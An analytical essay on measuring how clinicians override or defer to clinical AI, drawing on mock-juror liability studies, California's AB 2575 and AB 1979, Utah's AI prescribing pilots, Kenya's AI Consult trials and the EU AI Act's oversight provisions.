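A hospital that tracks agreement would see a small improvement, and one that reviews only overrides would see no change. If B gave up the least certain overrides first, the rest would be right more often, and B's judgement would seem to have improved. Only RSR and final accuracy would show the harm, and both require a reference standard. Even then, a reviewer who treated RSR as a measure of skill would be misled, because B can still tell when the AI is wrong.

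Fear of disagreeing with the AI does not always harm patients. Clinician A overrides the AI 70 times and is right in only 30 of them, so accepting the AI's recommendation in half of the 70 would raise A's score from 890 to 895. But if the same fear led Clinician B to accept half of the recommendations B now overrides, B would get 16 fewer cases right. A hospital that sees only agreement rates cannot tell whether a clinician is like A or like B.

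### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in an experiment reported in *NEJM AI*. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* gives the sample as 1,334 US residents aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient.

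Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the story, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the bleed the radiologist missed, compared with 50% when both had missed it and just over 56% when there was no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI agreed with the radiologist.

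If the groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people. Chance could not then plausibly explain the increase to 72.9%, but it could explain the difference between 50% and 56%. The brain bleed figures are therefore good evidence that an AI's correct flag counts against a radiologist who dismissed it, but weak evidence that an AI missing the same bleed protects the radiologist.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because jurors who hear only that the AI found the cancer may think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. In the invented screening programme, a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag would find it easier to explain why if the jury knew that 98% of the AI's lone flags were false alarms.

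The same group's 2026 study varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, with serious consequences. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) says the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

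Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty after a single reading, compared with 53%, still a majority, after two. The second version included both an independent first opinion and extra effort, so we can't tell which one participants valued. Answering first hasn't reliably made clinicians more accurate in the experiments described earlier, so jurors may be rewarding a procedure that looks careful but does little for patients. Answering first does give the hospital an initial judgement to measure against, and here the clinician also benefits from having one on record.

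### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

In these experiments the AI was either right or made the same mistake as the radiologist. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied a treatment decision instead in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). In their hypothetical case, a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice.

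The study included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who answered in 2023 and 2024. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while lay juries commonly decide such cases in the United States. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

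| Who rated the decision | Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

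American adults rated doctors 0.42 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received. They also rated doctors 0.29 points lower for giving the nonstandard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. The AI's advice still affected those judgments, because a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice is rated lower for going against the AI but higher for giving the standard dose, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

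The German results are less consistent. German physicians clearly penalised going against the AI only when the dose was nonstandard, and German adults only when it was standard. Most ratings for doctors who went against the AI were around 5, so participants did not on average consider them unreasonable. The American pattern is more credible because it matches the results of an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), although both studies used the same story.

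### What mock juries cannot show

Participants in these studies read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses for both sides and deliberate together. An expert witness could explain why a careful radiologist might dismiss an AI flag. Winning a malpractice case also requires proof that the breach caused the injury, but Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that it did. Most cases never reach a jury because they settle out of court and out of the public record, according to Penn State, and Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents on AI in fields like radiology.

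The studies also begin with a harmed patient, so they can estimate how an AI's output affects blame after harm, but not how likely an override is to lead to a lawsuit. If 95 of every 100 overrides by an endocrinologist are right, at most five can lead to a claim over a missed cancer, and some of those patients will never sue.

I would therefore trust the direction of these results more than their size.

 

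Clinicians act on the risk they perceive, though, so reports of such findings may change their behaviour before any court rules. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that if you wrongly disagree with an AI, "this will be used against you". Patients then bear the cost of the extra scans and tests.

### What clinicians say about the pressure

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI that flags bleeding. Twenty-one (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. At least 19 therefore felt legally vulnerable overriding an AI that they did not say they trusted in such conflicts.

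People might accept advice they doubt under these conditions, but the survey did not measure whether anyone had. Twenty radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, which could mean anything from rechecking the scan to adding an unnecessary warning to the report.

Nurses face pressure from their employers as well as the courts. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional composite of real nurses. She spends the week looking for someone who can override the AI that schedules her shifts.

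Wells and Park identified tools through focus groups with nurses and a review of industry and news sources, then refined their list with feedback from a workshop. Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026), a Chinese news service, describes the nurses as union members. Such methods can uncover problems that hospitals do not record, but cannot show how common they are. Wells and Park cite a nurses' union survey and the Scientific American article that described the Nevada sepsis case for the claim about responsibility, so their report does not independently confirm either source. The three tools they examine most closely handle scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, so the report is weaker evidence about pressure to follow a diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

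Measuring overrides can add to the pressure on clinicians. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. A nurse who already feels watched may see an override dashboard as another way to find fault, whatever the hospital intends.

### California's two bills

In 2026, the California legislature passed two bills on these problems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on September 30.

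The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), covered workers who provide direct patient care. Its June 18 text would have barred employers from retaliating against them "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" clinical decision support. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care a reasonably careful professional would show in the same circumstances.

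Because of the word "solely", a hospital could have said that it disciplined a nurse for disobeying a senior colleague or delaying treatment, and the nurse would have had to show that the override was the only reason.

The bill would also have barred anyone sued for developing, modifying, selecting or deploying clinical decision support from arguing that a clinician's failure to override a harmful output was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that frees an earlier party from liability. If an AI recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse gave it, the developer could not have escaped liability altogether by arguing that the nurse should have caught the mistake. It could still have presented evidence that the nurse was partly at fault.

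Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who authored AB 2575, argued that employers press staff to defer to AI and that staff then take the blame when its advice fails. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill quotes this statement, which gives no examples of such pressure or blame. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. Reding said that hospital corporations want machines to overrule nurses and nurses to keep quiet about it.

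A coalition of health care and business groups replied that the bill would create "perverse liability incentives" and impair the oversight of clinical quality. The concern about oversight matters because a hospital has to be able to act when someone keeps overriding correct warnings. The bill's standard-of-care clause seems to allow this, but a cautious hospital might still have avoided reviewing overrides for fear of a retaliation complaint. In the spring, the Medical Board listed the California Medical Association and the California Radiological Society among the bill's opponents. Physicians may have had mixed interests, since the bill would have protected them as workers but exposed practices that chose or deployed a faulty AI to liability.

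Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). This is a real difficulty, because deciding whether a clinician was punished for an override or for poor care requires judging the care. Legislators could address it by having independent clinicians advise the Commissioner. The objection does not apply to the clause about lawsuits, because courts would have interpreted it. Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message does not discuss that clause.

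Newsom signed AB 1979. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) says the July 2 version requires health facilities and practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when clinical decision support informs their care. That version also bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that legally require a licence. The regulator of the facility or profession concerned enforces these rules.

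The California Hospital Association had opposed an earlier version, objecting in *CHA Position* (Farouk, 2026) that the definitions covered ordinary alerts and risk scores, and that hospitals would have to "ensure" something only the individual clinician can do. The duty to take reasonable steps partly addresses the second objection but leaves open what counts as reasonable. A nurse could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides has not preserved independent judgement, but AB 1979 lacks the explicit protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have given workers.

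*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the result but said there was still work to do on AI in health care.

### Protecting doctors from liability

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

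The month before, the AMA had published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs. Radiologists have disagreed about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

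A liability shield could make the measurement problem worse. It would most obviously help a doctor who followed wrong advice, because the AI product would have contributed to the injury. The radiologist in the mock trials had rejected correct advice, and a court might well decide that the radiologist, not the product, caused the harm. If the law protected only doctors who followed wrong advice, accepting every output would become even safer legally. A shield meant to preserve judgement would have to cover both reasonable overrides and reasonable acceptances. Disclosing performance data is a better-supported proposal, given how mock jurors responded to error rates.

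### Whether override records protect clinicians

A detailed override record can help a clinician's defense if it shows that they looked at the patient, had a reason and arranged follow-up, but it can help the plaintiff if it shows that they saw a correct warning and dismissed it in four seconds. None of the experiments described here tested how jurors respond to a written reason, so the evidence for either effect is indirect.

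Recording a reason for disagreeing matters because the AI's output may be kept anyway. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images themselves. If the clinician's reason isn't recorded too, the jury will see the AI's flag but not why the clinician disagreed. The double-reading study also suggests that jurors give some credit for evidence of care. However, its participants were told as fact that both readings took place, while a real radiologist would have to prove the first one did.

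Accurate timestamps matter too. Some radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues worried about AI output that appeared after they had signed their report, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. A later reader might think the radiologist had ignored the AI's flag, even though it appeared only after signing. This is not an override by the definition used here, and a record of when the output first appeared on the radiologist's screen would prove that.

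A careless record is harder to defend. A clinician who picks "clinical judgement" from a menu 40 times in one shift may seem to be choosing it out of habit, even if all 40 decisions were sound. Staff should never add reasons after learning the outcome, because the edit history could make an honest explanation look like a cover-up. A hospital should also record the AI's local false-alarm rate for each software version, so that a clinician can show years later how reliable its flags were at the time.

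The most damaging entry might be an honest note that a clinician accepted a recommendation despite doubting it. If a clinician writes "I think this is wrong but followed the AI", the hospital gets the information it needs about pressure to accept recommendations, but a plaintiff's lawyer can use the note as an admission. Clinicians should be able to escalate such a case instead. A hospital that wants to know how often staff follow the AI despite doubts should ask them anonymously, outside the patient's record. Before promising anyone confidentiality, it should also find out which internal reviews a plaintiff could obtain.

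### Separating pressure from poor judgement

A hospital can test whether clinicians feel pressure to agree with the AI by giving them old cases in which some of the AI's outputs have been made wrong on purpose. It would tell a random half of the clinicians that their results are anonymous and the other half that a manager will see each override. Both groups know they are taking a test, so any extra attention should affect them equally. Suppose the anonymous group rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and the observed group rejects 50%. The 30-point gap would be the effect of being watched, and training clinicians to read scans better would not close it.

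Data from routine care are easier to collect but can provide only weaker evidence that clinicians feel pressure to agree with the AI. Fear of missing a diagnosis discourages clinicians from dismissing an AI's warning, but gives them little reason to accept its all-clear when they suspect disease. If overrides of warnings fall after a lawsuit or disciplinary case while overrides of all-clears stay level, pressure is a plausible cause. The hospital should first rule out a software update that made the warnings more accurate.

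## Reading the indicators together in daily use

Overrides may fall after a lawsuit because clinicians are afraid, but also because the AI has improved or because staff no longer open its outputs. A hospital needs several figures side by side to tell these apart. Four are enough to begin with:

- **Outputs opened:** the share of AI outputs that a clinician displayed
- **Overrides:** the share of opened outputs that the clinician decided against, with partial acceptances counted separately
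- **Audited decisions:** samples of both overrides and acceptances, which reviewers check against a reference standard or, failing that, the chart
- **Disagreements resolved:** how many cases staff escalated, how long each took, and how often the first decision changed

The override rate should be a share of opened outputs, since clinicians can't override an output they haven't seen. Suppose clinicians open 700 of 1,000 outputs in one month and override 56, then open 350 of 1,000 the next month and override 28. The override rate is 8% in both months. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs would give 5.6% and 2.8%, making it look as if clinicians had become much more willing to accept the AI's recommendations when they hadn't.

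Learning why staff leave outputs unopened requires asking them. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) paired usage records from Penda's consultations between February and October 2024 with accounts from 42 staff members.

### A month of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations a month, and 3% of them are wrong. Clinicians open every recommendation. Without the AI, they would be right in 80% of the cases it gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong.

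| | Cases | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician first right | 776 | 776 | 0 |
| AI right, clinician first wrong | 194 | 150 | 44 |
| AI wrong, clinician first right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| AI wrong, clinician first wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 944 | 56 |

Suppose overrides halve to 28 while the AI's accuracy stays the same. If right and wrong overrides both fell by half, clinicians would get 954 cases right instead of 938, because most of their overrides were mistakes. But they would also accept 24 of the AI's 30 errors instead of 18, and RSR would drop from 50% to 25%. If they had instead become better at spotting errors, the drop would have come from wrong overrides, and reviewers would find that most of the remaining overrides were right.

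The table lists other combinations and what a hospital might check first.

| What changes | What it suggests | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall, AI accuracy and outputs opened stay level | More deference, fear of blame, or fewer mistaken overrides | Audited acceptances and overrides |
| Outputs opened fall, override rate stays level | Slow software, heavy workload or lost interest | Use by hour and by ward |
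| Overrides rise, and most prove right | The AI has got worse, or the patients have changed | Software version, scanner and case mix |
| Overrides rise, and most prove wrong | Distrust, perhaps after one visible error | Staff comments and recent incidents |
| Overrides stay level, wrong acceptances rise | A new kind of AI error that staff do not notice | The cases themselves, grouped by type of error |
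| Escalations rise, but the first decision nearly always stands | The trigger is too broad, or reviewers side with colleagues by habit | Later outcomes of escalated cases |

These figures will vary by chance alone. With an average of 56 overrides a month, any count from about 42 to 70 is unremarkable. A hospital that tracks four indicators in ten departments has 40 figures to inspect each month, and about two of them will fall outside their usual ranges even if nothing has changed.

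### How few cases carry the information

Only 24 of the 1,000 cases say anything about RSR, because the clinician must have been right at first and the AI wrong. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(RSR × (1 − RSR) ÷ number of cases).

An RSR of 50% measured on 24 cases has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

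| Recommendations | Cases that inform RSR | Margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 20 points |
| 4,000 | 96 | 10 points |
| 16,000 | 384 | 5 points |

If 20 clinicians shared the month's work, each would have about one informative case. A hospital therefore can't rank individuals by RSR from routine data, and has to use planted errors if it needs to assess one person. Even the department's RSR may take months to become useful, and someone must determine the correct answer for every case.

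Auditing a sample of acceptances takes less work, but a purely random sample contains few wrong ones. Eighteen of the 944 acceptances are wrong, so a random sample of 50 would contain about one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Recorded first judgements allow a better sample. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 162 cases, 12 of them wrongly, while the other 782 acceptances, in which they had agreed from the start, include only six errors. Fifty audits of switches would find about four errors on average. To estimate the total, the hospital multiplies the share of errors in each sample by the size of the group it came from:

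162 × 4/50 + 782 × 0/50 ≈ 13.

The true figure is 18, and the sample has missed the errors that clinicians and the AI share. When reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 50 cases that is 6%, which would mean 47 shared errors here. The hospital should therefore report the two groups separately as well as the total. It can also look for shared errors among patients who come back with the same complaint.

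### Utah's first hundred prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages. They check the first 100 prescriptions before a pharmacy receives them, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and then review about 500 after the AI issues them. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes the second stage as ending at the 500th prescription, which would make it 400 prescriptions. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

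Suppose the physicians override none of the first 100 recommendations. That result would be compatible with a true override rate of up to about 3%, because at 3% there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no overrides in 100 recommendations (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

An override rate is lower than the error rate if reviewers miss errors:

highest plausible error rate ≈ highest plausible override rate ÷ share of errors that reviewers catch.

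The AI could be wrong in about 6% of cases if reviewers catch half of its errors, and in 15% if they catch a fifth. Finding no errors in 500 second-stage cases would lower the first bound to about 0.6%, but it would not show how many errors reviewers miss.

To estimate how many prescribing errors go unseen, two physicians can review the same prescriptions separately. Suppose that over several hundred prescriptions one finds six errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first physician caught four of the second's eight, which suggests that the first catches about half of all errors and that there are about 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten different errors, so about two remain unseen. The method assumes that an error one physician misses is no harder for the other to catch. Subtle errors are probably hard for both, so the real total would be higher.

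In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and its rate of agreement with physicians depends on how their reviews are counted. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of cases. If two physicians reviewed every case and the 91% is an average over their reviews, both agreed in 85% of cases (2 × 91 − 97), they disagreed with each other in 12%, and both rejected the renewal in 3%.

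The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. The figures also transfer poorly to acne, because a renewal continues a treatment a doctor has already chosen.

Both pilots loosen oversight after a set number of cases. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes. A count is easy to enforce, but a safer rule would also require a minimum detection rate and a maximum plausible error rate before each reduction in oversight.

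The later stages protect less well against a fault that appears after a software update. Suppose physicians review 20 prescriptions a week, the AI is wrong in 2% of them, and the physicians catch half of the errors. They would find an error only about once every five weeks.

Nolla has other sources of information. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that patients check in weekly and move to a clinician if they do not improve. The check-ins could show that a treatment isn't working, but not that the patient didn't need it.

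The company also sends the state monthly reports on patients served and outcomes observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives priority to core safety metrics, followed by economic and public health outcomes. Nolla's contract, the same office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), disclaims any state endorsement and forbids the company from excluding liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs. This liability gives Nolla a financial reason to find errors its reviewers missed.

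### What AI Consult's indicators proved

Penda's clinics in Kenya have the best-documented set of indicators, and researchers have compared some of them with patient outcomes. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits "left in red" fell to 20% where clinicians could see AI Consult's alerts and stayed at 40% where the software hid them. The comparison between groups is better evidence than a fall in one group alone, because easier cases or a more lenient prompt could also have caused such a fall.

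The hidden checks provided a second indicator, the share of visits in which the first output in any category was red. It fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software was less likely to flag.

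Korom and colleagues then checked whether the colours corresponded to errors by having physicians who did not know about the tool rate a sample of visits.

| Last output in the category | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours track errors in diagnosis and treatment but not in the choice of tests, so Penda had grounds to use them as indicators only for diagnosis and treatment. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. They also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, although two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed.

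Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in a randomised trial to test whether such improvements reach patients. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each.

Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, and neither establishes a benefit or a harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect as between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

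The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was a large improvement to expect when 98% of patients did well anyway. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation or death would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital cannot run a study that large, which is the main argument for process indicators.

The trial's results on specific treatments are less encouraging. Among patients with fever, 42% of those whose clinicians had the tool received proper antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed, compared with 46% of the others. Prescribing for malaria and treatment for high blood pressure did not clearly improve either. These groups were small, but the results raise the possibility that AI Consult improved clinicians' records more than the care they gave. On this evidence, a good "left in red" rate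 shows that clinicians respond to alerts and that experts prefer the resulting records, but not yet that patients recover more often.

Patients' behaviour can also mislead. In the earlier study, patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

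The trial also shows why audits must include acceptances. Of the 716 responses to red alerts that the expert panel considered unjustified, at most 232 rejected the advice outright. An audit of overrides alone would therefore have missed at least 484, about two-thirds, in which clinicians followed the advice fully or in part. Bad advice explains few of these, because the panel had found nearly all the outputs sound. Many clinicians had probably followed some of the advice but left out something important.

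### Changes over weeks and years

Use of a tool can fall sharply even when its output remains accurate. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, followed the introduction of a system called SHAKED in a large emergency department for four weeks. According to Yesil's summary, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

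Use also fell within each shift. The odds that a physician would open the tool dropped by 28% with each extra hour on duty. A physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil's explanation is fatigue, which is plausible, but a department may also get busier as a shift goes on, and the decline over four weeks could be due to the novelty wearing off.

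A hospital that counted only overrides might have read this decline as growing trust. Physicians were also far more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, so the outputs they opened were not typical. If those were harder cases, the override rate among opened outputs could have risen without any change in the AI or in physicians' judgement. Comparing the same hours and kinds of case in each period avoids much of this problem.

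Loss of unaided skill takes longer to appear and is harder to see, because good AI advice conceals it. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study does not prove that the AI caused the decline, but the drop is large enough to justify repeating the study.

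RSR can stay level despite such a loss. In the invented month, clinicians are initially right in 24 of the 30 cases where the AI errs, and they keep 12 of those answers. If their unaided accuracy on these cases fell from 80% to 60%, they would be initially right in 18 and, with the same RSR of 50%, keep nine, so more patients would receive the AI's error.

A hospital should therefore also track the accuracy of clinicians' first judgements, made before they see the AI's recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 cases with a reference standard in each period. Careless first answers would also look like lost skill, but occasional sessions on old cases without AI would help to distinguish the two.

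### When the rate becomes a target

Clinicians at Penda knew how their "left in red" rates ranked. They could improve these rates by treating patients better, by following a wrong alert, or by rewording the notes until the alert disappeared, and all three would change the rate in the same way.

The 2025 study contains a hint of the third. Language models that rated the visits found 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be explained by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Clinicians had been writing notes to satisfy one language model, and another model then graded those notes. But the physicians also found fewer errors, so rewording cannot easily explain all of the improvement.

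Ranking clinicians did not work for everyone. The tenth with the lowest rates reached zero, but the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again late in the study. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have stopped engaging with the tool, and publishing a league table is unlikely to change that.

The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are a better guide to what AI Consult does when clinicians are not trying to meet a target. In routine use, a hospital can protect its indicators by reporting them by department instead of by individual, and by selecting cases for audit at random and without notice. Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

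A minimum override rate would be just as easy to game. If a hospital expected clinicians to reject at least 5% of outputs to prove they were thinking for themselves, clinicians could meet the quota with trivial changes. In the Utah pilots, the companies whose physicians conduct the reviews benefit when those reviews go well, which is a reason to have outsiders repeat a sample of them.

### What accreditors and the EU ask for

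Official guidance gives hospitals little help in choosing indicators. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. This voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals govern their AI tools, train staff, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after deployment, and report safety events. The monitoring it describes mainly covers the tool and its results. It does not name override rates, audits of acceptances or any measure of whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong.

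Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article includes an indicator or a threshold, so a system with a working override button might satisfy much of the wording even if nobody used the button.

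EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For most other high-risk uses, including software that triages emergency patients, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At 1,000 recommendations a month, six months of logs would include about 144 cases usable for calculating RSR, enough for a margin of error of eight percentage points. But a cancer that the AI missed may take more than a year to be discovered. If a hospital deleted its logs after six months, the record of what the clinician saw would be gone by the time anyone knew whether the clinician or the AI had been right.
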